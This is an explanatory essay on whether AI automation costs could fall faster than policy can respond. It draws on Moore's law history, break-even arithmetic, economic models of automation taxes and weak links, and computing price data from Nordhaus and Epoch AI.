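# Could the cost of AI automation fall faster than policy can respond?

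## The claim and the arithmetic of doubling

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. For most of its history, it took over routine physical and clerical work. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends it to writing, programming, customer service and research, and the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly. Some people expect AI to keep improving by steady doublings, as computer chips did under Moore's law, and the cost of automating human work to fall too fast for workers and governments to adjust.

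The forecast is a chain of four steps:

1. AI capability doubles at a regular interval.
2. The cost of automating a given task falls with it.
3. Firms then replace labour quickly.
4. The harm to workers arrives before policy does.

Any of the four steps in this chain can fail. AI capability may stop doubling, or may improve mainly at tasks nobody pays for. The price of running a model may collapse while the price of finished work barely moves, because a person still has to check it. A firm that could save money with AI may need years to reorganise around it, or may keep its staff and produce more. A government may act in time, or its existing programmes may be enough to handle the effects. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a chance of about 41%.

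The question involves four speeds: how fast AI capability grows, how fast a given capability gets cheaper, how fast firms adopt it, and how fast policy responds. People easily mistake a measurement of one for a measurement of another, as they have with Moore's law for decades.

### What Moore wrote

The law is named after Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, considered how many electronic components a chip should hold to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also makes a fatal defect more likely, so fewer chips work and the cost per working component eventually rises. In 1965 the cheapest number was about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling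 roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. The trend line rested on five points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*.

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) explained where the growth had come from. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a rise of about 65,000-fold. He attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips and a factor of 32 to finer lines, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, as engineers had learned to waste less of the chip's surface. Little waste was left to remove, perhaps another factor of four, so he cut the forecast to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

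Moore's 1965 forecast was good by most standards. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the chip-printing specialist Chris Mack counts some 32,000 components on a memory chip that Intel was preparing in 1975, half of what Moore had predicted. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, notes that the chip stored only 16,384 bits, though Moore's 1975 arithmetic treated it as if it had about 64,000 components. Even on the lower count, the forecast was only two doublings short, or two years late, after a decade of enormous growth.

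Tuomi traces how the meaning of Moore's law changed. In 1965 Moore counted the components on chips with the lowest cost per component; by 1975 he was counting those on the most complex chips. In the 1980s people began to describe the law as a doubling of transistors every 18 months. In the 1990s it became a doubling of processor power, and then of the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Mollick (2006) likewise describes several laws that replaced one another as the industry changed, which made the single law look more accurate than it was. Chip makers also used the law to set their production goals, so part of the regularity came from firms working to a shared timetable. A trend in another technology can be called a Moore's law without having such a timetable behind it.

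People now usually state Moore's law loosely. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *Three Observations* in February 2025 that it "changed the world at 2x every 18 months". Moore's first paper forecast that the number of components would double every 12 months, and his second forecast every 24. The 18-month rate matches only the fall in cost per component that he forecast in 1965. Critics also state the law loosely. Dave Karpf, who objects to Altman's reliance on it, describes the 1965 prediction as a doubling every two years with chip prices halving at the same rate. In 1965 Moore forecast a doubling every year and a slower fall in cost.

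### From a yearly factor to a halving time

Sources report rates of change in different forms, and a single formula puts them on one scale. Suppose a quantity grows by a factor *f* each year. After *t* years it has grown by *f* multiplied by itself *t* times, or *f*^*t*. Setting *f*^*t* equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives the doubling time:

months to double = 12 × ln 2 / ln *f*

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a cost falls *f*-fold each year, the same formula gives its halving time.

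One estimate puts the yearly gain in price-performance for computing, or how much calculation a dollar buys, at *f* = 1.51. The natural logarithm of 1.51 is 0.412 and that of 2 is 0.693, so the doubling time is about 20 months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed AI benchmark score falls by a factor of 13 each year. With *f* = 13, the logarithm is 2.565 and the halving time is a little over 3 months.

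| Rate | Yearly factor | Time to double or halve | Time for a hundredfold change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components on the most complex chips, forecast by Moore in 1975 | 1.41 | 24 months | 13.3 years |
| Computing per dollar | 1.51 | 20 months | 11.2 years |
| Cost per component, forecast by Moore in 1965 | 1.58 | 18 months | 10 years |
| Cost of a given level of AI, in *Three Observations* | 10 | 3.6 months | 2 years |
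| Cost of a fixed AI benchmark score, Epoch AI's estimate | 13 | 3.2 months | 1.8 years |

The last column shows why the forecast worries people. Suppose a task costs a hundred times as much by machine as by hand. It reaches break-even when the machine, with all costs counted, becomes as cheap as the person. That takes about eleven years if the machine's cost falls 1.51-fold a year, but under 22 months, less than one two-year term of the US Congress, if it falls 13-fold a year.

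There would also be little warning. At the faster rate, the machine still costs twice as much as the person three months before break-even, so an employer would see no reason to switch. All of this assumes that the whole cost of the task falls at the quoted rate, which often isn't true.

### Why doubling capability does not halve cost

In his first paper, Moore already forecast different trends for a chip's capability, its cost per component and its total cost. He expected the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component to double every 12 months, while the cost per component would fall to a tenth in five years, halving every 18 months. He also expected that chip to carry about 1,000 components in 1970, twenty times as many as in 1965. Since each component would cost a tenth as much, the whole chip would cost about twice as much to make.

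With AI, capability and cost can diverge further. A new model may handle jobs twice as long as its predecessor could, while short jobs cost the same as before. Or the best models may stop improving while competition and better software keep cutting the price of what they already do. In *Three Observations*, Altman treats capability and cost as following different laws. He writes that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount. If resources became ten times cheaper each year and spending stayed level, intelligence by this rule would rise by equal steps rather than double. Altman adds that the economic value of those equal steps grows faster than exponentially, but he offers no figures for that claim, and the forecast of sudden disruption depends heavily on it.

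The price of running a model also differs from the cost of a finished task. *Moore's Law And The Price Of A Useful Answer*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, gives the example of a customer who asks an AI help desk why a payment was reversed, follows its polished instructions and has to call again the next morning. The company records two very cheap conversations, but an employee then has to sort out both. The piece proposes counting the cost of a case that stays resolved, including staff time and correcting mistakes.

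Suppose a task costs $10 by machine, of which $2 pays for running the model and $8 for a person to check and correct the result. If the model's price falls 13-fold, the total falls only to $8.15. Further price falls cannot bring it below $8, so the cost of this task has no halving time. A model reliable enough to need no checking could cut the cost sharply in a single drop, but we cannot predict the date of that drop from the trend in model prices.

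### How fast earlier writers expected the change

The worry predates the computer chip. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes described "technological unemployment", which arises when ways of saving labour arrive faster than new uses for it. The speeds he had in mind were modest. He put the growth of technical efficiency at more than 1% a year, and at 1%, efficiency doubles in about 70 years. He expected living standards in the leading countries to rise between fourfold and eightfold in a century, or one doubling every 33 to 50 years. He called the unemployment a "temporary phase of maladjustment" and thought the larger change would come gradually, and he did not argue that governments would run out of time.

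Eighty years later, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012), two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, connected this worry to Moore's law in *Race Against The Machine*, a summary of their 2011 book. They used a story from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in which the inventor of chess asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. After 32 squares the emperor owes about four billion grains, the yield of a large field. By the 64th the pile is bigger than Mount Everest. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued that computing had just entered the second half of the board. An excerpt from the book in WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012) gives the calculation. It starts in 1958, when US statisticians made information technology a category of business investment, and allows 18 months per doubling, which puts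 the 32nd doubling in 2006.

The chessboard image conveys how doublings add up, but it is a weak way to date anything. With Moore's own two-year interval, the halfway mark moves from 2006 to 2022, and a different starting year moves it again. A steady exponential also has no special midpoint, because every square holds twice as much as the one before on both halves of the board.

The same excerpt has better evidence that a cost can fall faster than chips alone would allow. The computer scientist Martin Grötschel measured how quickly computers could solve a standard optimisation problem between 1988 and 2003. Processors became 1,000 times faster and algorithms 43,000 times faster, so computers could solve the problem 43 million times faster. By the formula above, processor speed doubled every 18 months, while the speed of solving the problem doubled every 7 months.

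Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued that skills and institutions had already fallen behind the technology, and that the digital revolution would still "take decades to fully play out".

Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* went furthest. It asked readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. At that rate, a $300,000 house would cost about $290 after twenty years. Altman argued that cheap machine labour would lower prices. If robots build a house from local materials with solar power, on land the owner already has, the house costs little more than renting the robots, and the rent is lower if other robots built them. This explains why prices might fall, but not why they would halve every two years, and it leaves out the price of land. In *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that land prices might rise dramatically. He also wrote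 that the world never changes all at once, though he thought the balance of power between capital and labour might need early intervention.

He has not settled what that intervention should be. "I don't think anyone knows what to do", he said of that balance in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in March. In April OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper proposing reform on the scale of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s. According to Fortune (2026), the paper describes the tax code, the labour market and the social safety net as dangerously unprepared. OpenAI gains when people believe its products will transform the economy, so its alarm is weak evidence that they will. But the paper does show that a leading AI company now publicly holds a version of the whole chain, including the part about government.

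### What it would mean to outrun policy

Here, technology outruns policy when serious and lasting losses occur before measures that could have prevented or compensated for them take effect. A worker who earns a third less for ten years after losing a job has suffered a lasting loss, but one who finds a similar job at similar pay two months later has not. A measure takes effect when the money or training reaches people, which may be long after a legislature votes. A government that fails to prevent layoffs can still be in time if it replaces the lost income, and existing unemployment insurance counts from the first day.

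Whether policy can respond in time depends on how long losses take to become serious and lasting, and on the policy lag, the time until a government measure takes effect. Both intervals start when the problem appears. Suppose lasting losses build up three years after the first layoffs and a new programme needs five years to reach the people who lost their jobs. Policy is then two years late, whether the price of AI halves every 3 months or every 20. The halving time affects how soon losses become serious and lasting, since cheaper machines give firms more reason to switch, but so does the adoption lag, the time between a technology becoming worth using and its being in wide use. If firms take ten years to adopt a machine that became cheap in two, a policy with a five-year lag may still take effect in time.

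## What economic theory says about falling costs and the speed of change

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask, for each task, whether a person or a machine does it more cheaply. A radiologist, for example, reads scans but also advises other doctors, and software may take over the scans long before the advice. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a standard version of this model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* For each task, the firm compares a worker's wage per unit of work with a machine's rental cost per unit, and picks the cheaper option. The machine's cost here is its full cost, including checking and corrections.

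The time to break-even follows from this rule. Let *c* be the full cost of doing the task by machine today, *w* the cost of having a person do it, and *f* the factor by which the machine's cost falls each year. After *t* years the machine costs *c*/*f*^*t*. Setting that equal to *w* and solving for *t* gives:

years to break-even = ln(*c*/*w*) / ln *f*

If a task costs ten times as much by machine as by hand, and the machine's cost falls 1.51-fold a year, the machine breaks even in about 5.6 years (ln 10 / ln 1.51). If its cost falls 13-fold a year, it breaks even in about 11 months (ln 10 / ln 13 = 0.90 years).

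The time needed to close the starting cost gap depends on the logarithm of that gap, so its size matters little when costs fall fast. Underestimating the machine's present cost tenfold makes the predicted date 5.6 years too early at the slower rate of decline, but 11 months too early at the faster one.

Over the long run, machines have improved relative to workers far more slowly than either rate. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950, machines have improved faster than workers by at least 3.6% a year in US private business and at least 9.5% a year in the industry that makes computers. A tenfold cost gap would take 64 years to close at the first rate and 24 at the second, or somewhat less if wages rise relative to the price of machines.

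### Costs that do not fall

Now suppose a person does a task for $40 and a machine does it for $400, but someone must also spend $30 worth of time checking the machine's work. The machine's own cost must then fall to $10, which is a 40-fold drop and not a tenfold one. If *k* is the cost of checking, the formula becomes:

years to break-even = ln(*c*/(*w* − *k*)) / ln *f*

The wait grows from 5.6 to 9 years at the slower rate, and from 11 to 17 months at the faster rate. If checking costs $39, the machine's cost must fall 400-fold to break even, which takes 28 months at the faster rate. If checking costs $45, even a free machine would not break even.

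When the machine's cost falls 13-fold a year, the need to check its work delays automation by only months, unless checking costs nearly as much as the person, in which case it prevents automation altogether.

The slowest-falling cost also eventually makes up most of the total. In the $30 example, the machine accounts for 93% of the initial $430. If the machine's cost falls 13-fold each year, the total falls sevenfold in the first year, by almost half in the second and by 7% in the third. By then nearly all of the total is the $30 paid for human checking. The employer can therefore never save more than $10 of the original $40, and might not think that worth a reorganisation.

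### Weak links

A whole economy can run into the same limit. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if the supply of some tasks is unlimited. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks in short supply weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts the standard example of the space shuttle Challenger, which a faulty rubber seal destroyed in 1986.

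Jones and Tonetti work out an extreme case. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes. Those tasks stop limiting output, which then depends only on the rest:

new GDP / old GDP = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that all the work a person could do remotely with a computer makes up a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, making that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by 18%. In a later version of the calculation, which Conversable Economist reports, replacing half of all inputs raises GDP by 19%, which matches the formula with σ at 0.2.

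These results depend heavily on σ. For the same third of GDP, total GDP rises by 50% if σ is 0.5 and more than triples if σ is 0.75. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model those estimates are an upper limit on σ. They also note that the share of business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, while computing power grew enormously. If cheap computing could easily substitute for everything else, that share should have risen. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but its user's productivity has not risen in proportion.

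Conversable Economist concludes from this that AI's effect on growth will be modest for a decade or two. That may be right, but a small rise in GDP doesn't imply a small shock to workers. In the 18% example, people who used to earn a third of GDP must find other work. If the weak-links argument is right, society's gains from automation are limited, and so is the surplus available to compensate those who lose.

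Weak links protect workers better when they are tasks within a job. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones recalls the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. When software handles three quarters of a job's tasks, the remaining quarter can become more valuable, and wages can rise. But wages fall when software handles all the tasks, as self-driving cars would for Uber drivers.

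Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation and research speed each other up. If AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, growth nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a newer run of this faster case, in Jones's May slides, growth is 13% in 2040.

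The faster case, labelled "Moore's Law Everywhere" in the slides, is slower than its name suggests. In the March paper, machines in this case gain on people by 9.5% a year, so their advantage doubles about every seven years. Moore's law implies a doubling every two years, and the price of a fixed level of AI performance has recently been halving about every three months. The 9.5% figure isn't absurd, because it is an average over all the machines used in making computers and electronics, and much of the cost of a finished task does fall slowly. But this simulation does not test the forecast that automation costs will collapse within a few years.

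Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about growth to weak links. Bayesian Investor, replying for the optimists in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts that output will run into bottlenecks but expects robots to match typical human workers at general labour around 2030. After that, the scarce inputs would be things like energy, and a low σ would no longer mean that human labour limits growth. On that view, growth reaches at least 30% a year by 2040. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether robots will soon do ordinary physical work, which historical estimates of σ cannot settle.

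### Why speed matters in itself

Three groups of economists have found reasons to slow down a technology even if it eventually makes everyone richer. Their arguments all start from the fact that people change occupations slowly.

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) model the economy as a set of "islands", each representing a kind of job. On some islands, a machine arrives that can do the work, and it gets cheaper every year. As long as people and machines do the same job, employers won't pay a person more than the machine costs, so wages on those islands fall with the machine's cost. Workers can avoid these falling wages by moving to another island, where wages are rising.

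Lehr and Restrepo assume that only 2.7% of workers leave routine jobs each year, a rate chosen to match the record of Americans who held such jobs in 1985. At that rate, 76% are still there after ten years. Employment in the affected jobs also falls as workers retire and newcomers start their careers elsewhere, but it still takes about 15 years to halve. If the cost of automation falls gradually, more workers have time to leave before wages drop far.

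This leads to a formula for the best tax on using the machines. For each group of workers, multiply three things and then add up the results:

(group's total wages / spending on the machines) × (extra value to society of giving this group a dollar) × (percentage fall in its wage when machine use rises 1%)

The tax should be high at first, when many people are stuck in affected jobs and short of money, and fade to zero as they leave those jobs. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that automation cut the incomes of affected routine workers by 12% between 1985 and 2000, and that their incomes recovered by 2025. Over the whole period, this made those workers 1% to 3% worse off, and the best tax would have removed that loss.

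Lehr and Restrepo do not conclude that technical progress should slow down. A small tax on automation raises revenue and reduces output only slightly, because it deters firms only from using machines that are barely cheaper than workers. Slower progress makes every machine more expensive and raises no revenue. For routine jobs, they found no gain from slower progress, even without a tax. Jones and Tonetti's model supports the point about barely cheaper machines, since a firm that automates at break-even saves nothing at first and gains only as the machine improves. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo also favour a tax on automation, because automating tasks at this margin adds little productivity but displaces workers.

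Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, justify a similar policy without assuming that the government wants to redistribute income. Displaced workers expect to earn more once they have retrained or found new work, so they would like to borrow in the meantime, but lenders won't lend them enough. A dollar now is therefore worth much more to them than a dollar in ten years. Firms ignore this and discount future profits at the market interest rate, so they automate too fast. In the basic version of the model, a tax on automation combined with help for job changers can make displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off.

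In the fuller version, which Beraja and Zorzi fitted to US data, some people do lose. Under the best tax, half of the automation happens in 22 years instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%. In the working-paper version, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) estimated a gain of 4%, twenty times as much, so I trust the direction of this result more than its size.

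The third argument is that a robot tax can help a government support routine workers when it cannot tell who they are. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017, revised 2020) models a government that observes people's incomes but not their occupations. If it supports low-paid routine workers generously, better-paid people can work fewer hours, report the same income and collect the support too. A robot tax raises routine wages and lowers other wages, which makes doing so less attractive and allows more generous support. Workers in the model cannot change occupation once they have started work, so the tax helps only those who chose theirs before automation costs fell, and it ends when they retire. The government also has to keep its promise to end the tax. It would be tempted to tax robots again at every later date, and if young people expected that, fewer of them would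 train for non-routine work.

| Study | Best tax on automation | The case for it disappears if |
|---|---|---|
| Lehr and Restrepo | 7.5–10% in 1985–1995, falling to 1% by 2020 in the fastest phase-out | the government can send money to exactly the workers whom automation hurts |
| Beraja and Zorzi | About 5% at first, 7% after a decade, near zero by year 25 | transfers can fully make up for workers' inability to borrow |
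| Rebelo and colleagues | 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% from 2028, 0.6% from 2038, then zero | the government can tax each type of worker differently |

The conditions in the last column are hard to meet. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that payments from the US programme for workers who lose jobs to trade rose by less than one cent for every dollar of lost labour income. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching the tax's benefit through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 per automated worker, far more in total than the trade programme's budget.

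But these taxes are suited to slow change. Lehr and Restrepo assume that the new machines cut costs by about 30% over two decades. In their model, a 10% tax raises the wages of people still in the job by 10%, because those wages equal the machine's cost including tax. If the machine's cost falls 1.51-fold a year, that gain disappears in under three months. If it falls 13-fold a year, the gain lasts two weeks, and holding wages steady for a full year would take a 1,200% tax. None of the three studies computes the best policy for a shock that fast. Taxes of the size the studies recommend would barely slow such a shock, so workers would depend on firms being slow to adopt the machines or on the government replacing their income directly.

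### What delay costs

Delaying automation also means forgoing savings, and those savings grow quickly when costs fall fast. At break-even, delay forgoes almost nothing because the machine costs as much as the person. A year later, if the machine's cost has fallen 13-fold, it could do the $40 task for about $3.

Estimates of how much output the whole economy would lose by restricting AI depend on the same assumptions as the growth forecasts. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares allowing AI agents to replace workers and researchers with permanently limiting AI to assisting people. Across many simulations, annual growth is on average 3.8 percentage points higher with agents, and GDP is about 3.6 times larger by 2045. Giving up the agents would make sense only if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8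 times current annual GDP.

Most of that gap follows from how Sytsma defines the two worlds. Human population growth limits research in the world without agents, while copies of AI researchers remove that limit in the world with them. The comparison also assumes that the agents are safe and that there are no transition costs, although those costs are the main reason to consider delay. Finally, it estimates the loss from a twenty-year prohibition, whereas the taxes discussed above slow automation and are then phased out.

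A short delay in automation costs much less if weak links hold back growth. If automating all remote-capable work would raise GDP by 18%, postponing it by one year would cost at most 18% of one year's GDP.

### The same doubling, different wages

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, build Moore's law into a model of wages. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computation a machine needs to perform them. In their model, machines can at any time do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level grows exponentially.

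The outcome then depends mainly on how many very complex tasks there are. If each doubling of the complexity machines can handle lets them take over a tenth of the tasks that people still do, people still do 35% of today's tasks after ten doublings, and some tasks always remain. If instead the hardest human task is only about a thousand times as complex as what machines can do today, ten doublings are enough to automate every task, but someone tracking only the doublings could not tell which case applied.

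Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

- **Business as usual.** There is no limit to how complex tasks can be, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining ones each period. Output and wages rise forever. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the model, puts output growth at about 2% a year.
- **AGI in 20 years.** Task complexity has an upper limit. Output grows much faster than in business as usual, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
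- **AGI in 5 years.** The limit is closer, growth is up to ten times the business-as-usual rate, and wages collapse sooner.
- **A burst of automation.** AI quickly takes over many tasks, perhaps most office work, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse and later recover.

Wages can collapse before machines can do every task if automation outpaces investment in machines. Once machines can do enough tasks, there are more workers than the remaining human-only tasks require. The surplus workers compete with machines, and wages fall to the cost of using a machine for the same work. If the economy then builds enough machines, labour becomes scarce again and wages rise, as happens after the burst of automation. Timely policy matters most in this case, because income support would have to last only until wages recover.

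Policy can also slow automation on the way to AGI, which brings workers large gains but makes the economy forgo a growing share of output. A society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judges and priests. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even when machines could do everything. If minerals were scarce, growth would stall and wages could still collapse.

The dates in these scenarios are assumptions. Korinek and Suh took the 5 and 20 years from a range that Hinton gave in May 2023. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks machines had already taken over, and they call their numbers preliminary. Their growth explosion comes before 2060 only if all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Models like these can show what has to be true for wages to rise or collapse. If enough essential tasks remain impossible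 to automate, wages can rise forever. If all of them can eventually be automated and society reserves no work for people, wages collapse, and the doubling time affects only when that happens.

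## What the price history of computing shows

Economic models of automation have to assume how fast machines get cheaper. Computing has the longest record of falling machine prices, so it can show how long a fast decline lasts and how well people could have predicted it.

### From clerks to microprocessors

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated the cost of calculation back to 1850, when people did nearly all of it by hand. He measured how much standard calculating work a person or device could do per second, and what that work cost. He couldn't use transistor counts over so long a period because clerks and adding machines don't have transistors.

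His unit of computing power is one person working by hand, who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. He rated early machines by how fast they added. For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, he used a formula that also included memory, the length of the numbers a machine handled, and the time it spent on input and output. He rated later machines by benchmark programs, which included chess and word processing, and linked these measures into one index. The study covers 253 devices. He calculated each machine's cost by charging 10% interest and 10% depreciation a year, adding estimated operating costs, and assuming 2,000 hours of use.

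Linking different measures could have caused errors to accumulate, so Nordhaus checked the index directly. A colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a personal computer. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person based on those times, compared with 410 billion in the index. The figures from before 1945 are much rougher. Nordhaus found reasonably reliable price and performance data for only 12 of the 32 technologies he examined from before 1940.

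Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a calculation fell about seven-trillion-fold after inflation, and nearly all of that fall came after the war. Nordhaus gives logarithmic rates, in which "45% a year" means that cost falls 1.57-fold. Converted to yearly factors, his estimates are:

| Period | Yearly factor by which cost fell | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 1.01 | More than 100 years |
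| 1945–1955 | 1.57 | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 1.53 | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 1.44 | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 1.24 | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 2.10 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 1.84 | 14 months |

The rate of decline in computing prices before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nordhaus's best estimate for the break is 1944, though nearby years fit the data about as well. Around that time, engineers replaced gears and levers with relays and vacuum tubes, and worked out how to store a program inside the machine. Someone extrapolating in 1940 from ninety years of data would have missed the computer revolution. The fast decline began before anyone had made a chip and twenty years before Moore's first paper, so Moore's law describes one part of a longer trend.

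Computing is also an extreme case. Its price relative to wages halved about every 18 months in the six decades after the Second World War, whereas electricity's halved about every 12 years in the half-century after its introduction. Nordhaus knew of no other good or service whose productivity had grown nearly as fast as computing's, so a forecaster who assumes a similar rate for another machine is assuming it will match the fastest growth he knew of.

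Even within computing, the rate of improvement depends on what is measured. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. The count doubled every 25 months, close to Moore's 1975 forecast. After 1985, the cost of calculation halved about twice as often.

Computers got cheaper more slowly than calculation did. Between 1990 and the early 2000s, the official US price index for personal computers, which adjusts for quality, halved about every 29 months, while Nordhaus's estimate of the cost of calculation halved about every 14. One reason is that government statisticians valued a computer by its components and did not measure its speed. Another is that much of a computer's price came from its disks, ports, casing and assembly, which were probably not getting cheaper as quickly as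 its processor. In late 2005, for example, an $809 Dell contained a $218 processor.

### Why the trend lasted and how it weakened

Chips improved for decades mainly because transistors shrank. Engineers could fit more of them on a chip, and for a long time the power each one used fell in proportion to its area. A chip with twice as many transistors in the same area therefore used no more electricity and gave off no more heat. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, let engineers keep raising the clock speed, the rate at which a processor steps through its instructions.

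The industry's shared timetable also helped. From the 1990s, chip makers published a roadmap of the feature sizes and equipment that each future generation of chips would need, so suppliers of lenses, chemicals and testing machines could invest years ahead, expecting their customers to be ready on time.

The industry also kept hiring more researchers while the doubling time held steady. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The philosopher David Thorstad cites this growing effort as a reason to doubt that self-improving AI systems would improve ever faster. If AI takes over much of the research, effort could grow faster than the number of trained people allows, but each doubling may also keep getting harder.

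Dennard scaling ended around 2004. Smaller transistors no longer used proportionately less power, heat became a limit, and clock speeds stalled. Chip makers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's work with newer benchmark scores. They found that the speed of a single task improved more slowly after about 2005, but the number of tasks a chip could finish in a given time kept growing at about the old rate until around 2015. The stall in clock speeds therefore had much less effect on work that splits into many parallel pieces, as most AI calculation does. Coyle and Hampton conclude that the cost of computing has kept falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

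Katja Grace (2017), of the research project AI Impacts, found a sharper slowdown. For a couple of decades, the price of computing had fallen tenfold about every four years, or by half every 14 months. In the recent data, a tenfold fall took about twelve years, or 43 months for each halving. Grace called the data "a real mess" and the conclusion tentative.

AI chips have since improved much faster than that. Epoch AI compares two chips from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips: the P100, launched in 2016, and the GB300, which went on sale in 2025. The newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation but performs roughly 200 times as many calculations, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computation. That gain took nine years, whereas at the pace Grace measured it would have taken 19. The measures differ, and Grace may well have been right about the hardware she examined, but anyone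 who extrapolated her figures to AI chips would have greatly underestimated their improvement.

### What a dollar spent on AI chips buys

Epoch AI divides the computing performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At the central rate, it doubles every 1.7 years. The cost of calculation fell at about the same rate in the twenty years after the Second World War, and faster between 1985 and 2006. A machine that costs a hundred times too much today would break even in 15 years at the low end of the interval and in 9 at the high end.

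The growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation. An analyst would have estimated a doubling time of 12 years using data from only the first half of the period, but one year using data from only the second half.

The estimate uses the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, which real programs seldom reach. It also leaves out the cost of the rest of the server, and it prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers, so they look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. Still, no plausible correction would bring the rate near the 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a fixed AI benchmark score. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year, better models, better software and competition must account for the remaining factor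 of nearly nine. Those sources have limits too, but we can't estimate them from the price history of chips.

### Time or experience

Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost depend on time, so that it falls by a constant percentage each year. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, in which cost depends on experience:

cost = *a* × (total units produced so far)^(−*b*)

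Here *a* and *b* are constants for each technology. If *b* is 0.32, every doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%.

Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast as long as total production grows at a steady rate. If production doubles every two years, for example, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall 20% every two years, which is also a version of Moore's law. The forecasts differ when production speeds up or slows down. In a slump, costs fall more slowly under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's law. The difference matters for the taxes on automation that some economists favour. Under Wright's law, but not Moore's, a tax that reduces purchases of a machine also slows the fall in its price, which gives workers more time than the tax's direct effect on purchases would.

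Quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, while performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold, which is quick but not exceptional by computing's standards. This doesn't refute Wright's law, because chip makers learn from every chip they make, including those for phones and laptops. The AI boom may therefore have added much less to their total experience than the spending suggests.

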